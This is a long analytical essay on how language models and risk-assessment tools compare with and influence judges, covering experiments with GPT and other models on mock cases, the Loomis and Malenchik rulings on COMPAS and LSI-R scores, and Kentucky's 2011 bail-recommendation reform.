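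The car accident case is a better test of the discretion theory. If judges departed from the formal answer because the law gave them room to, they should have done so mainly in South Dakota, where the standard is flexible, and seldom in Wyoming, where the rule is firm. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence of such a difference. With only about 30 judges per state, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives the theory little support. The departures did not follow sympathy either, which rules out the most obvious just reason for them. According to the law school's account of the lecture, judges also made some factual and legal errors that discretion cannot excuse. GPT-4.1 scored about the same as the judges, and few people would attribute its departures from the formal answer to wisdom.

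Posner and Saran also rely on the comparison with students. If experienced judges do the job better than students, and GPT-4o resembles the students, then GPT-4o lacks something that judges have. But experience can teach bad habits as well as good judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies that found judges influenced by irrelevant starting numbers (anchoring), by the defendant's gender and by whether the defendant belongs to their own social group. Asylum judges reach widely different results even where courts assign cases at random, and some studies suggest that judges occasionally become less likely to grant a claim because they have just granted others. Experienced judges depart from the rules in all these ways, and few people would consider these departures just.

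No neutral benchmark could settle the matter. *Silicon Formalism* defines an error as a departure from the law but concedes that, under a flexible standard, a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, but it keeps any bias that most of the judges share. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, but that does not make them right, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

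These experiments can establish which facts change a decision, but whether a fact ought to change it depends on the law and on what judges are for. Posner and Saran acknowledge this in the introduction to *Judge AI*, where they write that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions of jurisprudence that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

### What changes a model's answer

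The models' formalism depends partly on what the user asks for. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Similar prompts had failed in Posner and Saran's single case.

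Giving a model a different role can change the kind of decision it makes. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. Across 432,000 decisions, the jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from an opposite background and more lenient towards those who shared their own. The models may have been acting out the profiles in their prompts, but the results still show that language models are not always indifferent to who the defendant is.

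The past cases that a user supplies can also affect a model's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how models apply written approval policies outside the courts. Under public policies, the recorded outcomes of past cases shifted decisions by about 42 percentage points for the model DeepSeek and 33 for the model Luna. Luna's decisions shifted by 28 points even on cases that it had decided the same way twice without precedents, so the effect wasn't limited to close calls. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found that precedents had little effect on their models. If the approval results carry over to courts, whoever selects the past cases can change the decision, and a model that seems to follow precedent may partly be copying outcomes.

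Mock cases also limit what the experiments show about judges. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) reviews the field and concludes that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges plausibly generalise to real courts. Both experiments used here meet that standard better than most. But the judges worked for under an hour, and nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their answers. In the war crimes appeal they were also applying foreign law. If these conditions made the judges less careful, they would look more erratic than they are in their own courtrooms. There is no comparable reason to expect a language model to be less consistent in a mock case.

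### Whether producing a judgment is judging

Some legal scholars object to such comparisons because a language model can produce a text that reads like a judgment without doing the work of a judge. A judge resolves a dispute in the name of the state by applying the law to facts that the judge has established. This requires questioning people and assessing how they respond, interpreting the law, using discretion where the law allows it, and giving reasons that justify the decision.

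The objection draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. Someone who moves chess pieces at random and happens to make only legal moves has not followed the rules of chess. The scholars conclude that the model and the judge differ in kind, so better models will not close the gap. A country that wanted AI judges would first have to rethink what a court is.

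A language model's legal writing can resemble a judge's even when its reasoning is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They got 72% of the facts right on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. One examiner remarked that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This is a good reason to check a model's reasoning closely, but it doesn't prove that models and judges differ in kind, since careful readers caught the errors and a later model might not make them.

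Nobody can observe the process inside a human judge either, which is the best reply to the scholars. Courts assess a judge's work by the written reasons, and in the war crimes experiment those reasons left out the factor that best explained the rulings. If reasons count only when they reveal what motivated the decision, many human judgments would fail along with the models'. Posner raises the same doubt about models, saying it is unclear whether the reasons they give motivate their decisions. He also points out that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. That could explain why GPT-4o's ruling followed the kind of reasoning judges put in their opinions.

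This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. Both experiments supplied the facts in writing, so neither tested whether a model can question a witness. A judge also holds an office, with a duty to hear the parties and explain the result to them, and a model does not gain that office by writing well. This second point concerns authority more than mental processes. Posner took a similar position in his lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School, saying that in very close cases he would rather have a person toss the coin than a language model, because people can then dispute the result.

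*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement between the two positions, in which a model contributes to the opinion but the judge retains responsibility for the decision and "ultimate epistemic control", meaning the final say over what the court accepts as true and persuasive. The judge has real control only if they can tell which parts of the model's answer deserve belief.

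### When the model gives the contrary answer

Some judges already consult chatbots when they write rulings, so they need a way to handle an answer that contradicts their own. Suppose a judge in Wyoming has applied the law of the state where both drivers live, but a chatbot's answer is that Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Because this is a claim about the law, the judge can check it in the case reports. If it is correct, the judge has made a mistake, and judicial independence is no reason to leave it uncorrected.

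Suppose the case is in South Dakota. The model may be right that courts there usually give great weight to where the parties live, and the judge can check that too. But the standard is the most significant relationship, and the judge may have found that other connections matter more in this case. If the model and the judge rely on the same authorities and facts, the model's answer reflects a choice of method, namely how far to follow the usual result when the law leaves room to depart from it. That choice belongs to the judge, within the limits set by statutes and higher courts.

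A perfectly formalist model would contradict both a judge who had misread a precedent and one who had a good reason to distinguish it, so the disagreement alone does not show which has happened. Changing the instruction can help the judge find out. If the answer reverses when the judge asks for a just result instead of a strictly legal one, as Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest it often will, the difference lies in the method the judge requested. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, so the judge has to check the authorities in either case.

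Asking the same model ten times adds little, because every answer reflects the same training and any errors it introduced. Other models may disagree, as GPT-4.1 often did with GPT-5 over the car accident. Models also don't reliably show how ordinary people would read a text. A panellist in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* concluded that models fail an "ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that three models' answers to survey questions differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a typical individual's did. A judge who wants to know how people understand something should therefore treat one model's view as roughly one more person's opinion, rather than as a poll.

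If the judge checks the law and still disagrees with the model, the judge should be willing to state the reason in the judgment. An appeal court can examine a reason such as "This precedent concerned a different kind of assistance." "I felt sorry for the defendant" may be acceptable in sentencing, but not on a point of law, and a judge who would leave it out of the written reasons should reconsider the ruling.

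## State v. Loomis: a sentence supported by a secret risk score

An appeal court can ask a judge to explain rejecting a tool's answer, but a judge who agrees with the tool may also owe an explanation. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin trial judge and a commercial risk score both put the defendant at high risk, and the company that sold the score would not disclose how it was calculated. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), also set rules for using such scores at sentencing. Two justices wrote concurring opinions, and nobody dissented.

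### The plea, the score and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a car without its owner's consent and two firearms offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to driving the car without consent. The prosecutors dismissed the other three charges but had them "read in". In Wisconsin, a judge can consider read-in charges when choosing a sentence but cannot exceed the maximum for the convictions, which in this case was 17 and a half years.

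Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. The supplier, Northpointe, had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The assessment's risk section shows three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report included a warning against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone.

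The prosecutor nevertheless asked Horne to use the scores in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools all suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He also believed the prosecutors' account of the shooting and treated it as a serious aggravating factor. He imposed a total of six years in prison followed by five years of supervision for the two convictions.

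Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not built for decisions about incarceration, and that a judge reading the report's bar charts could not tell whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request. He said he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

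### Three objections under due process

Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated it in three ways.

Loomis first objected that he could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him, as was his right, because Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed the death penalty partly because of a confidential report that the defence never saw. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the assessment. Loomis could see his scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also offer other evidence that the scores were wrong.

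This gives a defendant some protection against wrong input data, but not much. A defendant who proves that the list should show 10 arrests instead of 12 still cannot tell whether the mistake changed the score. In its *Reply Brief* (2015), filed at an earlier stage of the appeal, the defence also made the broader objection that the report should not be used at all, and said it was not alleging any particular inaccuracy. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* separates a right to information about the algorithm from a right to know the scores. Loomis had the scores, but the court did not give him the algorithm.

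The second objection was that COMPAS describes groups, while a defendant has a right to an individualized sentence. According to Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, a person who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offence on record. Bradley accepted that making such a score the determinative factor in a sentence would raise a due process problem. But she reasoned that the score gives the judge more complete information when considered alongside other evidence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and she expected judges to use similar discretion.

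Her answer is reasonable, though limited. A judge who predicts reoffending from experience is also generalising from other people. A sentence is individual when the judge looks for private information and other facts that set this defendant apart, and a score does not prevent the judge from doing so.

The third objection concerned COMPAS's use of gender, which the two sides could not agree on because the formula was secret. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, and the State replied that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. Bradley concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought a claim under the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not decide whether an accurate generalisation about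 men could still be unlawful discrimination.

### What the court allowed and what it forbade

Under Bradley's opinion, a sentencing judge may use a COMPAS risk score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and responding to violations

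A judge may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits in writing. It should also warn the judge that:

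1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
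5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions and not for sentencing.

The court wanted the authorities to update these warnings as research appeared, for instance if somebody tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. A judge who asks whether someone can live safely under supervision is often choosing between probation and prison, so the answer helps to decide whether that person is incarcerated. The rules are consistent only if "determine" means "settle", so that a judge may consider the score but may not treat it as decisive. Courts also cannot easily limit scores to diverting low-risk people from prison. In Virginia, for example, people with high scores received longer sentences.

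### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that Bradley's opinion used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. The appeals court that referred the case had asked whether due process prohibits judges from "relying on" COMPAS, as quoted in the On Point blog's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing*. Using dictionary definitions, Roggensack distinguished relying on something, which means depending on it, from considering it, which means observing it and weighing it with other things. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

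Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), had argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the "use and consideration" of the assessment violated his client's rights. Roggensack's distinction therefore settled how much weight a court could give the assessment, although Loomis had objected to the court giving it any.

The distinction between considering a risk score and relying on it becomes unclear in close cases. Suppose a judge sends someone to prison when the factors against them add up to at least 10 points. The offence contributes 5, the criminal record 4 and the risk score 2. The total is 11, so the defendant goes to prison, but without the score it would be 9 and the defendant would get probation. The judge has weighed the score with other factors and given it the least weight, which sounds like considering it. But the outcome also depended on the score, which is how Roggensack defines relying.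 If the record contributed 6 points instead, the total without the score would be 11, and the defendant would go to prison either way. Her rule clearly permits the score only in cases like this second one, where it doesn't change the outcome.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, the other concurring justice, wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also criticised her own court for refusing, without giving a reason, to let Northpointe file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. At oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Northpointe had a financial interest, but the court could have allowed for that, and its opinion cited the company's own publications anyway.

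### Whether the score tipped the balance

Because other factors must support the sentence on their own, the score's purpose is partly unclear. A judge can still use it to help decide how often someone should report to a probation officer or take a drug test.

Horne explained his choice of prison by saying that the offence and Loomis's history already suggested that supervision would fail, and that the score corroborated this. But Northpointe's guide states that its risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which Horne had in front of him, so the score was not independent evidence. A judge could still learn from it how often people with such records reoffend, which few judges can know from experience. That would be a good reason to consult the score, but then it should sometimes change the judge's mind, and the court's rule makes such a change hard to defend.

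Bradley's opinion combines two tests of whether a sentence can stand. The first is whether other factors could justify it, and the second is whether the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. A sentence can pass the first and fail the second, because the facts of a case usually support a range of sentences and a score may move the judge within that range.

This had already happened to Paul Zilly in Barron County, Wisconsin, whose case ProPublica described in *Machine Bias*, an investigation published in May 2016. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defence agreed on a year in county jail followed by supervision. At the hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, which were high for violent crime and medium for general reoffending, and said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected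 the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

Zilly's public defender challenged the sentence and called as a witness Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of using it as the only evidence for a decision. In November 2013, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would probably have given "one year, six months" originally. By his own estimate, the score had added six months, or a third, to the sentence. The revised sentence was still six months longer than the one agreed in the plea deal, so the score does not explain why he went beyond the deal.

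Babler made this statement nine months later, after hearing Brennan's testimony, so it may not describe his original reasons exactly. It is still rare evidence that a score changed a particular sentence. If he had said only that the thefts and Zilly's past justified two years, an appeal court applying the first test might well have agreed, and nobody would have known about the extra six months.

In Loomis's case, the evidence on the second test was Horne's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right. He believed that Loomis had taken part in a shooting, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But Horne gave the assurance while defending his own decision, and at sentencing he had listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. Bradley's conclusion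 that Horne gave the score "little or no weight" depends heavily on what Horne said afterwards. The assurance also helped to excuse the fact that Horne sentenced Loomis without most of the written warnings, which did not yet exist.

Even an honest judge may not know whether a risk score affected the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac needed large numbers of cases to detect the influence of Virginia's score, which no single file would have revealed. Courts could get better evidence in individual cases if judges recorded a provisional sentence before opening the assessment and then explained any change. Neither Bradley nor the concurring justices required this. Their rule gives judges some incentive to list the usual factors and say little about the score, since Babler's candour led to a reduction in the sentence he had imposed, while Horne's assurance helped to preserve his.

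### Malenchik: the length of a sentence and how it is served

Six years before *Loomis*, the Indiana Supreme Court faced a similar problem. Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The probation department gave him 41 points on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which put him in the high-risk category, and a second questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

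Justice Dickson (2010), in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, wrote for a unanimous court that risk scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances, the facts that justify a longer or shorter sentence. A judge may not use them to set the total length of a sentence, but may use them to decide how the offender serves it, including whether to suspend all or part of it, which treatment to order and the terms of probation. The court affirmed Malenchik's sentence because other evidence independently supported it, including his criminal history and his offending while on probation.

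The length of a sentence is hard to separate from how the offender serves it. Malenchik was sentenced to six years with two suspended, so he faced up to four in custody, before any credit for good behaviour. If a high score had persuaded the judge to suspend only one year, the sentence would still have been six years, but he would have faced up to five in custody. Indiana's rule allows a judge to use the score this way and treats the choice as a decision about the manner of the sentence.

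Malenchik's hearing also shows that a transcript may not reveal how a judge used a risk score. The court reporter's punctuation left it unclear whether the judge was citing the two assessments for the high risk of reoffending or for the several things the court had to do. Dickson admitted that his court could not tell which, but he concluded that the judge had not used the scores as an independent reason for a longer sentence, because the judge had given so many other reasons.

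Indiana's court supported the tools more strongly than Wisconsin's did. Dickson wrote that judges may use the scores "and if possible should", and he required no written warnings. He could quote at length from the LSI-R manual, so the method was less mysterious than that of COMPAS. The secrecy complaint in *Malenchik* was that the probation department had not given the defence the completed scoring sheets. The sheets matter because the probation officer has to make subjective ratings for the LSI-R, such as whether an offender has "some room for improvement". Dickson replied that the defendant could see the results in the presentence report and offer evidence against them, much as Bradley later told Loomis.

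Case Clips (2010), a weekly publication of Indiana's court administration, reports a companion decision in which the state's Supreme Court found no error when a trial judge disregarded a defendant's LSI-R score. Judges in Indiana may therefore use the score or ignore it, provided that other evidence supports the length of the sentence.

### Imperfect reports and secret formulas

The best defence of these rulings is that sentencing has never depended on perfect evidence. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply to sentencing in either state, and judges routinely read reports that contain a probation officer's impressions of a defendant's family, friends and attitude. Nobody can inspect how the officer formed those impressions. Bradley recalled her court's earlier warning against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment. Excluding a researched estimate would make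 judges rely more on such conclusions. Wisconsin's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), defended the sentence Horne imposed as a proper exercise of discretion. According to ProPublica, Remington agreed at the hearing that a score alone should not decide a sentence.

But a judge can ask a probation officer to explain the basis for an impression, and the defence can point out anything the officer misunderstood. Neither can question COMPAS in this way. A judge who reads in the written warnings that Northpointe keeps its weights secret, or that some studies found racial disparities, knows to be cautious but not whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) reports that law professor Danielle Citron called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to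 rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If she is right, such warnings may do little to reduce automation bias.

People can test how accurate a tool is on average even if its formula is secret. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. About 61% of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend did so. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A New York study of more than 16,000 people on probation found the tool 71% accurate but did not examine race. Wisconsin had used COMPAS throughout the state since 2012 without completing such a study of its own, although it did not need Northpointe's formula to do one.

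Outside testing cannot explain an individual score, so the defence needs the formula for that. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with only four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds elsewhere, courts gain little accuracy by using a secret formula. They could instead use one short enough for a defendant to recalculate the score by hand.

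### Later cases

The US Supreme Court declined to review *Loomis* in 2017, which left the Wisconsin rule in place without making it binding on other states. Indiana courts have continued to cite their state's 2010 decisions. vLex's database entry for *J.S. v. State* (2010), the companion case to *Malenchik*, lists an April 2023 appeal decision among the later cases and quotes another, *Morrell v. State*, in which the judges set out *Malenchik*'s limits on the use of scores.

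An Iowa case summarised by the legal research site Midpage raised the same difficulty as *Loomis*. The trial judge acknowledged that a risk assessment deserved only limited weight because its method was not transparent, but imposed the same sentence anyway, citing the harm to the victim and the community. The defendant, Martin, argued on appeal that the judge should not have considered the assessment at all without proof that it had been validated or a chance to challenge its basis. The State replied that Martin had known about the report and could have objected or offered his own evidence. Under the State's argument, the defence has to raise doubts about a method that nobody has explained to it.

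## Kentucky: what changed when bail judges were given a recommendation

A change in Kentucky's bail law in June 2011 let researchers study how a recommendation affects judges' decisions when the prediction behind it stays the same. Judges already had access to risk scores, and the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The change affected tens of thousands of cases, so it allowed a better test than Eric Loomis's case, where nobody could tell from a single file whether the COMPAS score had affected his sentence.

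### Bail decisions by telephone

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how Kentucky scored defendants. After an arrest, an officer of the state's pretrial service interviewed the defendant and filled in the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which was used to predict whether the defendant would be arrested again or miss court before trial. It had 12 yes-or-no questions, worth up to 24 points in total. For example, a defendant received 7 points for having another case pending and 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

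Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, who usually decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the points. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who could not raise the money could not use a bondsman.

After June 2011 the calls went much as before, except that the officer had to report the risk level, which had been optional, and low and moderate levels came with the recommendation. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, yet judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only about a third of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted judges to accept more risk, which was a policy choice that prediction could not settle.

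### What the law required from a judge who disagreed

The recommendation came from the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463*, a broad criminal justice law, and is worded more strongly than a recommendation. Under a new section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk. The defendant either promises to return or signs an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front. The court "shall release" a moderate-risk defendant in the same way but must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests.

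As enacted, the section did not mention the score. The duty to release depended on the defendant's actual risk, which the court had to assess for itself. A judge could therefore decide that someone with a moderate score was a high risk, perhaps because of private information. On its face, the text did not let a judge who agreed that the risk was moderate impose money bail anyway, because the legislature had already decided that moderate risk did not justify it.

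The law required written reasons for some refusals but not others. A separate provision of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* (2011), dealt with drug charges that usually lead to probation. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (Preston, 2011), a commentary for public defenders, explains the rule for misdemeanours.

| Decision | What the judge had to find | Written order with reasons |
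|---|---|---|
| Money bail despite a low or moderate score | The defendant poses more than a moderate risk | Not required by the section |
| No release through the $100-a-day jail credit | Flight risk or danger to others | Required |
| No release without money bail on certain drug charges | Flight risk or danger to self or others | Required |
| Bail above the cap for misdemeanours without injury or sexual contact | Flight risk or danger to others | Required |

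Under the jail credit, each day in custody counted as $100 towards bail. Preston told defence lawyers to watch for courts that had usually set bail at $5,000 for an offence and suddenly raised it to $25,000. Such an increase would lengthen the wait for release from 50 days to 250.

In practice, according to Albright, a judge could override the recommendation just by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Those words state a legal conclusion without supporting facts, so a reviewing court would learn very little from them. They are also much less than the written reasons required after a deviation alert in some Chinese courts. Preston predicted that courts that kept detaining people as before would either violate the new law or bend it to fit their habits, and he urged lawyers to appeal early and often.

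In July 2012 the legislature amended the Kentucky Revised Statutes to expressly require judges to consider the risk assessment when deciding on release. A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2015) would have replaced this requirement with one to make a written finding, with reasons specific to the defendant. The proposed finding was never added, and later text of the Kentucky Revised Statutes keeps the 2012 requirement.

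### Two theories about recommendations

Albright contrasts two explanations of how a recommendation might affect a judge. The first is that it only conveys information, because a judge who hears "release without money bail" can infer that the defendant's risk is low or moderate. By this account, the recommendation should have changed nothing if Kentucky's judges already knew the risk level.

Under the second, a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Albright assumes that judges want to avoid damage to their reputation. Let p be the probability that a defendant released without money bail is rearrested or misses court, and m the blame the judge would then face. Let q be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and d the cost to the judge of having detained someone. The judge requires money bail when

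q × d < p × m

In this model, a judge who required money bail faces no penalty if the defendant posts it and then commits a crime, because the strict decision then looks right.

Suppose q is 0.5, d is 1, p is 0.2 and m is 4. The judge's expected loss is 0.5 from money bail and 0.8 from release, so the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation halves m, the blame, to 2, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, although the predicted risk is still 20%. Both losses fall on the judge, unlike in the threshold formula introduced earlier.

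The second theory predicts that judges will release more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It predicts no change for high-risk defendants, for whom the legislature made no recommendation.

### What happened to bail decisions

Albright examined more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring method stayed the same. The sample leaves out offences for which the new law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because this change could have altered the mix of defendants.

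The first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, whom the reform did not cover. Before the reform, judges released 31% of the low-risk and moderate-risk group without money bail. That share rose by about 16 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly 50%. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. Albright found no sign of diverging trends, but the data include less than three months before the reform, so this check is weak. The estimate implies that judges still required money from about half of the people covered by the recommendation.

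The second method compares defendants close to the threshold. Someone with a pending case, earlier misdemeanour convictions, a missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse has 13 points. One more point, for missing court in a criminal traffic case, would make the total 14, and the recommendation would no longer apply even though the underlying risk is almost the same.

After the reform, defendants just below the threshold were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of this gap had other causes, because the risk label also changed from moderate to high at a score of 14, and defendants just above the threshold were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, gives an estimated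 effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 whom judges released without money bail.

That figure may be too high, because the reform also made officers report the risk level. If they had sometimes left it out before, part of the increase came from judges now hearing it. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. The ratio, 0.8, suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases before the reform.

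Now let R be the effect of the recommendation at the upper threshold, L the effect of the moderate label compared with the high one, and F the effect of the difference in felony convictions. In percentage points:

jump before the reform = 0.8L + F = 6.5

jump after the reform = R + L + F = 12.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives R = 6.2 − 0.2L. If neither L nor F is negative, L lies between 0 and 8.1, so R lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. For these marginal cases, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions from 16% to about 21% or 22%, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

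The range reflects only the unknown size of L. The real uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats the other numbers as exact, although the jumps before the reform are estimated from a few months of data. In the paper's November 2024 version, Albright gave a single figure of 40% for marginal cases, the top of the later range.

A simpler check avoids most of these adjustments. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with a score of 0, meaning no pending case, no earlier convictions and no missed court dates. A judge would have recognised these defendants as low risk from a short phone call, whether or not the officer mentioned the label. Yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 66%, which should not have happened if recommendations mattered only as information. This is the most persuasive result in the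 paper because it does not depend on an estimate of how often judges had heard the risk level.

Research elsewhere also suggests that recommendations have an effect of their own. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when officials made arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences. Hausman (2024), also cited by Albright, found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so this result separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions less clearly than Kentucky's does.

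### Whether blame explains the change

Albright inferred a change in judges' incentives from a change in their decisions. She did not measure how much blame judges expected or received, and the direct evidence on motive is anecdotal. Judges in New York City, for instance, said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

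Other explanations fit the same figures. The statute used the word "shall", so some judges may have been obeying it. Agreeing also saved a busy judge from giving even a brief reason. And judges may have learned how much risk the legislature considered acceptable, which is different from learning about the defendant. The results therefore count strongly against the theory that recommendations only reveal a prediction, but they do not show that fear of blame is the reason. They also may not apply to a supplier's recommendation, which no statute backs.

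If blame does matter, a recommendation matters because it changes whom the public holds responsible. A judge who follows a recommendation and releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature chose the threshold, but a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain has no such defence. The judge's legal authority is the same in both cases.

Sharing blame in this way is easier to justify when elected legislators set the threshold openly, because voters can remove them. If a supplier or court manager sets it, the judge can still share the blame, but the public may have no way to hold the supplier or manager to account.

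Kentucky's recommendations also put little pressure on a judge who wanted to be strict. Several Virginia judges had told Stevenson and Doleac that locking someone up needlessly hurts a judge far less than a release that goes wrong. That difference may be one reason money bail remained so common after the reform.

### The effect fades

Stevenson had studied the same reform earlier, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found a substantial change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released before trial. Presumably, some of the people judges spared from money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

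The change also wore off, with more than half of the initial effect gone by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the tool. No one oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

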